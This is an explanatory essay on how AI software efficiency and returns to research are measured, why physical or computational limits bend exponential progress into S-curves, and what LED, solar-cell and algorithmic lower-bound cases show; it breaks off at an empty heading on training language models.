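# How Ceilings and Physical Limits Distort Measures of AI Efficiency Progress

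## How AI efficiency and research returns are measured

AI systems improve partly because developers buy more computing power, or compute, and partly because developers learn to do more with the compute they have. Software progress refers to gains from better training algorithms, cleaner data and faster code on the same chips. Its pace matters to forecasters because AI systems already do a good deal of the research that produces it. If better software makes AI systems better at this research, progress might speed up sharply, but it might not, because further improvements also get harder to find. Assessing this quantitatively requires measuring how much software has improved and how much research that took.

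### Efficiency and doublings

Analysts measure software progress by fixing a task and tracking how much compute it takes. The efficiency of AI software at that task, written A, is the compute the task needed at a reference date divided by the compute it needs now. A equals 1 at the reference date and doubles whenever the compute requirement halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose from 1 to 700. This is about nine and a half doublings, or 2.8 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings).

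Analysts measure efficiency gains in ratios rather than in units of compute saved, because the ratio shows how much more work the same compute can do. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of compute and a task takes 100, so it can do the task 10 times. If researchers cut the requirement to 50 units, the laboratory can do the task 20 times. If a later improvement cuts the requirement from 10 units to 5, the laboratory can do the task 200 times instead of 100. The first improvement saved ten times as much compute per task as the later one, but analysts count each as one doubling because each doubled what the laboratory could do.

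Multiplying an efficiency ratio by physical compute also gives effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old software. In a 2026 newsletter essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho illustrates this with a curve of capability against training compute that shifts left as software improves. A developer can then reach the old capability with less compute, or use the same compute as before to reach a higher one.

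Training efficiency concerns the compute used to train a system to a given capability, and runtime efficiency concerns the compute used to run it. A laboratory may halve the compute needed to run a model without reducing the compute needed to train it. Most published estimates are of training efficiency.

### How fast efficiency has been rising

Analysts mostly estimate the yearly gain from records of released models. One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly their training compute fell with release date. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) instead ran small-scale training experiments with older and newer designs, then extrapolated to larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues compare these results with observational estimates by Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill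 and colleagues (2025), and with Ho's best guess from 2026. In the table, pre-training means the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and the doubling times are calculated from the yearly gains.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in A per year | Time for A to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3× | about 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Whole training process | 3.5× | about 7 months |
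| Ho (2026), for Epoch AI | Whole training process | 10× | under 4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pre-training, small scale | 1.5× | about 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pre-training, frontier scale | 2.5× | about 9 months |

These estimates are uncertain. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The Epoch AI essay gives an example of how noisy the data can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, roughly matched its performance, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Annualising that difference gives an implausible efficiency gain of 5 to the twelfth power, or about 240 million times, a year. Less extreme versions of the same noise affect the whole data set because few developers publish their training compute.

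The size of an efficiency gain can also depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer who only trains bigger models therefore gets a growing efficiency gain from the Transformer, an old invention, and in the records this looks like new software progress.

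There is even less evidence on runtime efficiency. Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and part of that drop came from cheaper hardware.

### The idea production function

What remains is to relate progress to the research behind it. The standard tool is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and which others have since applied to computer chips, crops and medicines:

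dA/dt = a · E^λ · A^(1−β)

On the left is the speed at which efficiency rises. E is research effort, which one might count in researchers, in money, or in some mixture of people and experiments. The constant a only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) is how strongly effort speeds progress. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) is how fast progress gets harder as efficiency rises, and its meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

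(1/A) · dA/dt = a · E^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, a team of constant size would achieve the same percentage gain in efficiency every year. If β is 1, the same team's annual percentage gain would halve each time efficiency doubled.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1, cumulative effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency. At r = 2 it has to grow by only about 41%, and at r = 0.5 it has to quadruple.

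*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes a shortcut for estimating r, which it calls the naive method. If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the growth rate on the left side of the second equation is constant. The right side must then be constant too, which requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and it can be estimated from two trend lines without knowing λ or β separately.

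### When AI does the research

So far E has been something that people supply from outside. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If runtime efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort becomes proportional to efficiency: E = kA, for some constant k. Put this into the equation for the growth rate and it becomes

(1/A) · dA/dt = a · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

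The sign of λ − β determines whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows down. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady exponential pace. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the feedback loop dies out.

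Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at the original rate takes about five weeks.

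The step E = kA holds exactly for runtime efficiency, but for training efficiency it requires an extra assumption. Better training efficiency gives a laboratory more capable researchers, not more of them, so the algebra works only if the extra capability is worth a proportional number of additional researchers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable. It matters because the existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows how close the runtime figure would be to them.

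### Current estimates of the returns to research

The values of λ and β in that example are averages over three subfields of AI research, taken from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. The language-model interval is the only one entirely above the threshold of 1, and its lower end is close to that threshold.

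Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting published papers in each subfield. For output, they had only an average growth rate and no year-by-year series, so they assumed that software had improved at a constant pace. Paper counts miss ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the Transformer's "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. Counting such contributions would probably lower the measured growth of effort and so raise r.

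Accounting for compute, by contrast, lowers r. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and in a software-only feedback loop the number of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate, from OpenAI's reported budget and some adjustments, that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute. If that share also measures how much compute contributes to research, and labour and compute can partly substitute for each other, the extra AI researchers supply only the remaining third of the effort. The value of r that matters for the feedback loop is then a third of the published one, which puts all three subfields below 1.

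Cunningham and colleagues use the shortcut and get r of about 1. They assume that efficiency tripled each year and that research inputs (staff and experimental compute) roughly tripled too. The estimate depends on the accuracy of both growth rates. Using Ho's 10× efficiency gain instead of 3×, with the same growth in inputs, gives r of about 2.1. But if much of the 10× comes from training ever larger models rather than from research, r is lower than 2.1, perhaps much lower.

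Better data helps only somewhat. The chess engine Stockfish has a detailed public record of its strength and the number of test games its developers ran, so Erdil and colleagues could compare methods. Dividing the growth rates gave r = 2.4, while fitting the full equation to the same record gave 0.83 (standard error 0.15). They had much less data for other kinds of software, and their central values there run from 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem) to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

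A good estimate of r also doesn't determine how fast progress would accelerate. That depends on the difference between λ and β, but because effort and efficiency have usually grown together, the data give a better estimate of their ratio than of either one. Halving both exponents in the example from Chan and colleagues leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then needs about 17 doublings instead of 8.5 and takes about 32 months instead of 17.

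### An equation with no last doubling

Seventeen doublings multiply efficiency by about 130,000. The equation allows this increase and any larger one. It includes diminishing returns, since a positive β makes each successive doubling harder, but enough effort always produces another. Even with r below 1, A keeps rising forever, though more and more slowly. With r above 1, if the doubling times in the original example keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months.

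Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down at that extreme. They remark in a note that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI progress runs into computational and physical limits, and say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. A single fixed task illustrates the difficulty. If a task now takes 50 units of compute and no method could do it with less than 40, then no amount of research can reduce the requirement from 50 to 25, yet the equation treats that step like any other doubling of efficiency.

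Erdil and colleagues offer a rule for deciding whether the equation suits a measure of progress. Exponential growth in effort should, in the long run, produce exponential growth in A. A task that requires some minimum amount of compute can't satisfy this rule indefinitely, because its efficiency must eventually level off, forming an S-curve, however fast effort grows.

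## Why steady progress turns into an S-curve near a limit

The task that uses 50 units of compute can't be done with fewer than 40, so its floor, written c_min, is 40 units. The other 10 are excess compute, which research can still remove. If researchers removed all of it, efficiency would rise by 25% and couldn't rise any further.

A floor on compute, c_min, also sets a ceiling on efficiency, A. If the task needed c_0 units of compute at the reference date, A can reach at most A_max = c_0 / c_min. The ceiling share, f, is A / A_max, which equals the floor divided by the compute now in use. Here f is 40/50, or 0.8. At f = 0.5, efficiency can double only once more.

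### From a constant share to a logistic curve

To get a curve over time, one has to assume something about how fast research removes the excess. The simplest assumption is that it removes the same share every year, at a rate g. (The rate compounds continuously, so a g of 0.69 halves the excess each year.) The compute needed at time t is then the floor plus whatever excess is left:

c(t) = c_min + (c_0 − c_min) · e^(−gt)

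Efficiency is c_0 divided by c(t). Dividing c_0 by the right-hand side, and then the top and bottom of the fraction by c_min, gives

A(t) = A_max / (1 + (A_max − 1) · e^(−gt))

This is the logistic curve, the S-shape that biologists use to model a population filling its habitat. At the start, the exponential term equals 1, so A is 1. For a long time afterwards, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and A grows almost exactly as e^(gt), which is exponential growth. Eventually the second term shrinks toward zero and A levels off at A_max.

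The growth rate is easier to work with than the curve. Efficiency rises at the same proportional rate at which compute falls. Compute falls by g times the excess, so as a proportion of the compute in use the fall is

(1/A) · dA/dt = g · (c − c_min) / c = g(1 − f)

An analyst who measures efficiency in doublings therefore gets a rate equal to g, the pace at which research shrinks the excess, multiplied by the excess's share of current compute. For the task at 50 units, that share is 0.2, so progress looks five times slower than the same research would have looked far from the floor.

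Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same equation without mentioning a floor. He starts from exponential growth, dA/dt = kA, and subtracts a damping term that is tiny at first and grows with the square of A, which gives dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. Replacing k with g and K with A_max gives the formula above multiplied by A. Ord's damping term stands for any effect like overcrowding. With a compute floor, it is the progress that analysts would have recorded if the floor could shrink too.

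### A task that starts at 1,000 times its floor

Suppose a task uses 1,000 times its floor at the reference date, and researchers halve the excess over that floor every year. In the table, the floor is 1 unit, and the last column shows how A would have grown without a floor.

| Year | Compute needed | Fall over the past year | A | A with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 500.5 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
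| 4 | 63.4 | 50% | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 47% | 114 | 128 |
| 9 | 2.95 | 40% | 339 | 512 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 33% | 506 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 1.49 | 25% | 672 | 2,048 |
| 12 | 1.24 | 16% | 804 | 4,096 |
| 13 | 1.12 | 10% | 891 | 8,192 |

Research removes half of the remaining excess compute every year. In the first year, the excess is 999 units, so halving it cuts total compute by about half, which counts as one doubling of efficiency. By the thirteenth year, only 0.24 excess units remain, and halving them cuts total compute by only a tenth, or about a seventh of a doubling.

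On an ordinary plot of A against time, the curve keeps getting steeper until about year 10, because the absolute yearly gain peaks when A reaches half its ceiling. By then the proportional growth rate has already fallen by half, though someone looking at the plot might think progress was at its height.

### How late the slowdown shows

Under the formula, the slowdown becomes obvious only in the last order of magnitude before the floor. At 100 times the floor, efficiency grows at 99% of the rate it would without one, and at 10 times the floor, it grows at 90% of that rate. In the example, efficiency takes 6.8 years to gain its first two orders of magnitude, compared with 6.6 years without a floor.

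A 10% drop in growth would be very hard to detect in AI data, because estimates of yearly efficiency gains differ from one another by far more than that. A long record of steady exponential progress is therefore weak evidence about limits. It suggests that the ceiling is probably at least 10 times the present level, but it fits a ceiling 100 times the present level about as well as one a trillion times that level.

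Researchers may have little time to study the slowdown once it is visible. Under the logistic, A takes about 2.2/g years to rise from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, and the same again to reach 90%. If efficiency triples each year when far from the ceiling, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI training, each stretch lasts two years. Growth would therefore slow from 90% of its full pace to 10% within four years. At Ho's tenfold yearly gain, that drop would take just under two years.

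*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, says that frictions usually bend very fast growth into an S-curve, but that nobody knows when they will set in for automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. If growth roughly follows a logistic curve, researchers will not be able to tell the date from past growth until it is close.

### The assumption behind the curve

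The logistic is one of several possible approaches to a limit, and it follows entirely from the assumption that research removes a constant share of the excess. This assumption has some support because it reproduces the steady exponential trend that analysts observe far from the floor, but so do many others. Nearly all compute is excess at that stage, so removing a constant share of the excess is practically the same as removing a constant share of the total. Analysts therefore can't tell from the observed trend which share will stay constant later.

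The share might well fall, because researchers tend to take the easy savings first and those left near the end may be in the parts of the problem that have long been hardest to improve. It might also rise, for instance if knowing what an optimal method looks like helps people find it. The table compares the logistic with one curve where the share falls and one where it rises, giving the growth rate as a percentage of its full pace. In the third column, the share removed each year falls from g towards zero as the floor approaches, in proportion to 1 − f. In the fourth, it rises from g towards 2g, in proportion to 1 + f.

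| Ceiling share f | Constant share (logistic) | Falling share | Rising share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 19% |

In a more extreme case, a single discovery could take a task straight to its floor, so progress would run at full pace and then stop. Some forecasters instead assume a ceiling that lowers r evenly with each doubling, which slows progress from the start. Ord doesn't commit to the logistic, and allows any damping term that begins near zero and eventually cancels growth.

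The rate g also depends on research effort, which has to keep growing to hold g steady because ideas get harder to find. If effort stops growing, progress will slow even far from any limit. Anyone testing the formula on real technologies has to consider both explanations for a slowdown.

### White LEDs

Lighting makes a good test because physicists can calculate the most light a watt could yield. The usual measure is luminous efficacy, in lumens per watt (lm/W), where a lumen is a unit of light weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. Efficacy corresponds to A, and the electricity needed per lumen to compute.

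The ceiling depends on how the task is defined. A lossless source of white light that shows colours reasonably well would give about 414 lm/W if its spectrum were made of a few narrow bands of colour, according to Pattison, Hansen and colleagues (2022) in *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities*, a report for the US Department of Energy. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, puts the limit at 250 to 370 lm/W, depending mainly on how much of the spectrum the light has to cover.

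The LEDs in ordinary lamps have a lower ceiling. They produce blue light and use a phosphor to turn part of it into green, yellow and red. Each converted photon loses some energy, because these colors carry less energy per photon than blue. The 2022 report puts the practical ceiling for phosphor LEDs at about 250 lm/W, after allowing for this loss and others that engineers don't expect to eliminate.

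*LED lighting efficacy* (Pattison, Hansen and Tsao, 2017) gives earlier figures for the same test conditions. Warm white LEDs went from about 40 lm/W to 137 in the decade to 2016, and reached 165 in 2020 according to the later report. Cool white LEDs went from about 85 lm/W in 2010 to 160 in 2016 and 185 in 2020. So the yearly gain shrank from 13% to 5% for warm white and from 11% to 4% for cool white.

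Checking whether it shrank as the formula predicts requires a separate test, such as fitting each curve to the figures up to 2016 and comparing its prediction for 2020 with the actual figure.

| Efficacy in 2020, lm/W | Warm white | Cool white |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage gain every year | 224 | 244 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 414 | 198 | 221 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 250 | 179 | 201 |
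| Actual | 165 | 185 |

The logistic is much more accurate than the exponential, especially with the lower ceiling. But its values are still too high for both kinds of LED, because progress slowed earlier than the formula allows. If the ceiling is 250, engineers removed 17% to 19% of the excess electricity each year before 2016 and only 11% each year afterwards.

Specialists made the same mistake on a larger scale. In a 2017 paper, Pattison and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the record, with a ceiling of 255 lm/W, and projected that warm white LEDs would reach 208 lm/W in 2020, but the actual figure was 165. They chose the right kind of curve and a sensible ceiling but overestimated the pace.

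The early slowdown has a plausible physical explanation. An LED lamp's overall efficiency is the product of the efficiencies of its stages. In 2016 the blue LED inside a good warm white lamp turned 66% of its electricity into light, the phosphor and colour mixing kept 63% of that, and the match between the resulting spectrum and the human eye was 78% of ideal, for an overall efficiency of about 33%. Most of the past improvement had come from the blue LED, whose efficiency engineers expect to peak at around 90%. A later study by Weinold, Kolesnikov and Anadón, summarised in Inside Lighting's *Six Core Insights from the LED Revolution* (2025), found that several components were within 10 percentage points of their physical limits and only the match to the eye could still improve much. As the stages that engineers knew how to improve neared their limits, more of the remaining room for improvement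 lay in the stage where they had made less progress.

Commercial choices may account for some of it too. The 2022 report describes how manufacturers give up efficacy for lower cost or better colour, and a buyer who already has a cheap and efficient lamp may prefer either to more efficacy. That would lower g even without a physical limit.

A comparison within the industry avoids some of these difficulties. Instead of using a phosphor, engineers can mix light from red, amber, green and blue LEDs, a design with a practical ceiling of about 330 lm/W. Between 2016 and 2020 its estimated efficacy rose from about 90 to 138 lm/W, or 11% a year, while warm white phosphor LEDs gained 5% a year and cool white ones 4%. In 2016 mixed light was at 27% of its ceiling, warm white at 55% and cool white at 64%, so the technologies with more room to improve grew faster, as the formula predicts. However, the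 figures for mixed light are calculated from the performance of the separate colours, and weak green and amber LEDs left some unusually large gains to make.

Laboratory devices fit the formula less well. Semiconductor Today's *Cree breaks 300lm/W efficacy barrier for white LEDs* (2014) reports that Cree raised its record from 276 to 303 lm/W in 13 months. That is about 9% a year at roughly 70% of the 414 lm/W ceiling, close to the rate at which commercial cool white LEDs improved at 30% of it. The formula predicts that growth should have fallen by more than half between those points. One interval doesn't prove much, because Cree's test conditions differed from those in the Department of Energy figures and a company can choose when to announce a record. But the result does show that a white LED can exceed 250 lm/W, so that figure is a judgement about practical products.

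The evidence since 2020 is patchier but mostly suggests slow growth. Samsung's best mid-power LED went from 220 lm/W in 2017 to 235 in a later version, according to LEDs Magazine's *Packaged LED news Samsung amps color Lumileds amps performance*. The International Solid State Lighting Alliance (ISA, 2025) concludes from limited data that improvement is slowing. In contrast, LightNOW's *Streetlight claims 250 lm/W* (2025) describes a street light from a Chinese company, EXC, that reportedly delivers 250 lm/W as a complete product. Good street lights in 2020 kept about 72% of the efficacy of their LEDs, and the Department of Energy's long-term goal for lamps and fixtures is 86%. Even at 86%, EXC would need LEDs of about 290 lm/W. LightNOW notes that the claim needs independent verification.

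### Silicon solar cells

Silicon solar cells are much closer to their limit than LEDs are. A cell's efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy that it turns into electricity. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives 33.7% as the general limit for cells made of a single light-absorbing material. Physicists usually put silicon's own limit lower, at about 29.4%.

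The Chinese manufacturer LONGi set all the recent records. Its cells reached 26.81% efficiency in late 2022 (PV Tech, *LONGi sets new world record efficiency for silicon solar cells*), 27.3% in May 2024 (pv magazine, *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, 2024), and 27.81% in April 2025. LONGi (2026) announced 28.04% in January 2026 and 28.13% that April.

Proportional gains should be tiny this close to the ceiling, and from late 2022 to April 2026 the record improved by just under 5% in total, or 1.4% a year. For each watt of electricity, a cell needs 3.73 watts of sunlight at 26.81% efficiency and 3.55 at 28.13%, and it would need 3.40 at the limit. The excess over the limit therefore fell from 0.33 watts to 0.15, so LONGi's engineers removed more than half of it in about three and a half years.

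The excess shrank by about 14% a year up to May 2024 and by about 24% a year after that. A logistic curve through the first two records predicts 27.8% for April 2026, but the actual figure was 28.13%. On this evidence, silicon slowed later than the formula predicts. Its yearly percentage gain rose slightly, from 1.2% to 1.6%, whereas the formula predicts a fall of more than a quarter.

That conclusion rests on a third of a percentage point, and the way the cell was measured could account for all of it. Testers masked the edges of the record cell, where silicon cells tend to perform worst, and close to a ceiling that choice can matter as much as a year of research. The physicist Martin Green, whose group keeps the record tables, told pv magazine for *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) that measuring the whole cell is the more sensible way to compare silicon designs with each other.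 Measured whole, LONGi's best cell reached 27.8%. If the 2022 and 2024 records were also for whole cells, silicon has followed the logistic almost exactly.

Solar engineers have found a way past silicon's limit by adding a layer of perovskite, a material that makes better use of the part of sunlight that silicon converts poorly. According to pv Europe, LONGi's best cell of this kind reached 35.5% efficiency in July 2026, and the design's theoretical limit is about 43%. Ord makes a similar point about AI, where an optimal neural network might still be far worse than the best possible use of the same compute.

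The value of f therefore depends on which ceiling is used. The 28.1% silicon cell has reached 96% of silicon's limit, so the formula gives growth at 4% of its full pace. The same cell is at 65% of the 43% limit for the two-layer design, so growth could still run at about a third of its full pace with a switch to that design.

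## The least compute a fixed task can need

Physicists can calculate the efficiency ceiling for a lamp or a solar cell from the behaviour of light. For a computing task, the ceiling depends on the least compute the task can need. To find it, mathematicians look for a lower bound, a minimum number of steps that any algorithm for the task must take, including algorithms nobody has thought of yet.

Floors are much harder to establish than improvements. A single method that does a task in 50 steps shows that the task takes at most 50, but proving that it takes at least 40 requires ruling out every method that takes 39 or fewer. Such a proof starts from rules about what counts as a step and which inputs a method has to handle. Usually the method has to handle every input of a given size, and mathematicians judge it by its worst case. Most mathematicians count operations, but *Energy-Efficient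 Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) counts the bits an algorithm erases, which gives a separate floor on energy.

### Sorting by comparison

Suppose an algorithm sorts n items using only comparisons between two items at a time. The items can start in n! different orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to rearrange each of them differently. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different sequences of results. If 2^k is smaller than n!, at least two starting orders must produce the same sequence. The algorithm then rearranges both in the same way and gets at least one of them wrong. So k has to be at least log2(n!).

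Five items can be in any of 120 orders. Six comparisons can distinguish only 64 of them, so sorting five items takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case, and a known method never needs more. This counting argument doesn't always give the exact minimum. For twelve items it gives 29, but a computer search in the 1960s showed that the true minimum is 30.

The floor for sorting a million items is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. It never needs more than 18.95 million comparisons, so its ceiling share was already at least 0.97, and no later method could raise efficiency by more than 2.5%.

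Programmers have still made sorting much faster since 1945, partly with methods that the bound doesn't cover. To sort the ages of a million people, for example, a program can count how many people are each age and then write the ages out in order, without comparing any two.

### Reading the input

A simpler argument gives a floor for finding the largest of n numbers by comparing them. An algorithm has to rule out every number except the largest, and each comparison rules out at most one, so it needs at least n − 1 comparisons. Going through the list and keeping the largest number so far takes exactly n − 1, so no further reduction is possible.

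The argument works only where every part of the input can change the answer. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about 20 looks, because the order lets the algorithm skip the rest. Even where the argument works, the minimum it gives is often too low. Each comparison involves two items, so the argument shows only that sorting a million items takes at least half a million comparisons, when the real minimum is 37 times that.

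### Spanning trees

Mathematicians recently settled a problem for which the reading argument was nearly enough. Given a network of points and possible links, each with a weight, the task is to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. If the network stays connected when any single link is removed, a link that the algorithm never compares could be the lightest or the heaviest, and the answer depends on which. Each comparison covers two links, so m links need at least m/2 comparisons, and the floor grows at least in proportion to m.

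Researchers have long had methods that almost match that. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a method in 1995 that takes time proportional to m on average, but it relies on random choices. Chazelle's method of 2000 needs no randomness, and its running time is proportional to m times a factor that grows extremely slowly and stays below about 5 for any network that could exist. Two years later Pettie and Ramachandran designed an algorithm and proved it optimal, up to a constant factor, without knowing how fast it was. It divides the network into tiny pieces and looks up the best strategy for each in a table compiled by brute force. Its speed was still an open question in August 2026, according to *Find a deterministic linear-time comparison-based MST algorithm*, an entry in an online list of unsolved problems.

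Khanna, Putterman and Song answered this question on 23 November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, proving that a constant number of comparisons per link is always enough. The task can therefore be done within a constant factor of its floor.

A constant factor can still account for a lot of compute, though. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that the first explicit figure was 944 comparisons per link. He cut this to 5.824 and proved that some networks need more than 1.641. On those networks, further research can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a factor of 3.55.

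A small example shows how his proof of the higher floor goes beyond counting answers. Take six points and join every pair, which makes 15 links. Counting answers cannot prove that this network needs more than 15 comparisons, because 15 links have only 2^15 subsets. Now split the points into two groups of three. Suppose the three links inside one group are the cheapest, the three inside the other come next, and the nine between the groups cost the most. The minimum spanning tree leaves out the most expensive link in each group and includes the cheapest of the nine. Finding those three links takes at least 2, 2 and 8 comparisons, and each of these 12 could go either way, so the algorithm must allow for at least 2^12, or 4,096, sequences of results. There are ten ways to split the points, and no two can produce the same tree, so no two can share a sequence. That makes at least 40,960 sequences,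 but 15 comparisons can produce only 32,768, so some set of costs requires a sixteenth comparison.

### A floor that was only assumed

The month before, AI systems had removed one of the best-known floors in computer science. It concerned 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves three true-or-false variables, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". An algorithm can always try every combination of values, but n variables have 2^n combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. If so, adding some fixed number of variables would always double the least possible work.

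Nobody had proved this hypothesis, but researchers relied on it to derive many other floors. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One is that if the hypothesis held, trying every possible group of k points in a network would be essentially the best way to find a group whose points are all linked to each other.

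In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(n · log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, found by an internal Claude model. Both results have computer-checked proofs. Fortnow points out that the floors derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer justifies them.

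The refutation removes a supposed limit on how efficiency could grow for larger problems, but it has no effect on how fast anyone can solve 3-SAT today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions). No computer could store a problem that large. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

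Experts had good reasons to trust the hypothesis, but these were mostly about whether researchers could disprove it. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that we can't be completely confident in assumptions like the hypothesis's stronger version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a passage Gasarch had drafted about two years earlier on the case for a similar conjecture, that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. His main reason for believing it was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which, he says, isn't mathematical evidence.

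### Matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Here the experts made the opposite mistake and expected the minimum compute to be lower than it is.

The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and any method has to write them all, so the work grows at least as fast as n². The school method uses n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. According to Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers expected that the exponent could eventually get as close to 2 as anyone liked. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026, and on 24 November proved that it can't go any lower. Any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs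 at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions it uses.

Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 550 billion multiplications with the school method and 97 billion with Strassen's. The new floor is 319 million. The output has only 67 million entries, so using its size as the floor would overestimate the possible improvement almost fivefold, and by more for larger matrices.

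This floor also applies only under certain rules. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch notes that it doesn't cover Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, so a method that manipulates the digits of the numbers might still do better. Knowing the minimum rate at which work grows with n also reveals little about how much work is needed at the sizes that matter in practice, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

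### What a proved floor tells an analyst

The true floor lies between the proved floor and the compute that the best known method uses. Dividing the proved floor by a method's compute therefore gives the method's lowest possible ceiling share, which determines the largest number of doublings that can remain.

| Task | Proved floor | Known method | Lowest possible ceiling share | Most doublings left |
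|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a million items | 18.49 million comparisons | 18.95 million (merge sort) | 98% | 0.04 |
| Spanning tree on the hardest networks, per link | 1.641 comparisons | 5.824 comparisons | 28% | 1.8 |
| Multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 319 million multiplications | 97 billion (Strassen) | 0.3% | 8.2 |

The floor determines how much further progress is possible in sorting, but for matrices the remaining gain could be anywhere from nothing to 300-fold. An assumed floor can't rule out any amount of progress, because we know only that nobody has got below it so far.

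A long period without progress is equally ambiguous. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) and found that around half had improved little or not at all. Some families don't improve because their first good method was already optimal, as merge sort nearly was, and others because researchers are stuck. Progress on spanning trees looked stuck from 2000 until 2026, although the remaining gap was tiny. Progress on matrix multiplication seemed to be slowing with the exponent near 2.37, but then the exponent fell further in two months than it had in decades.

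### Training a language model

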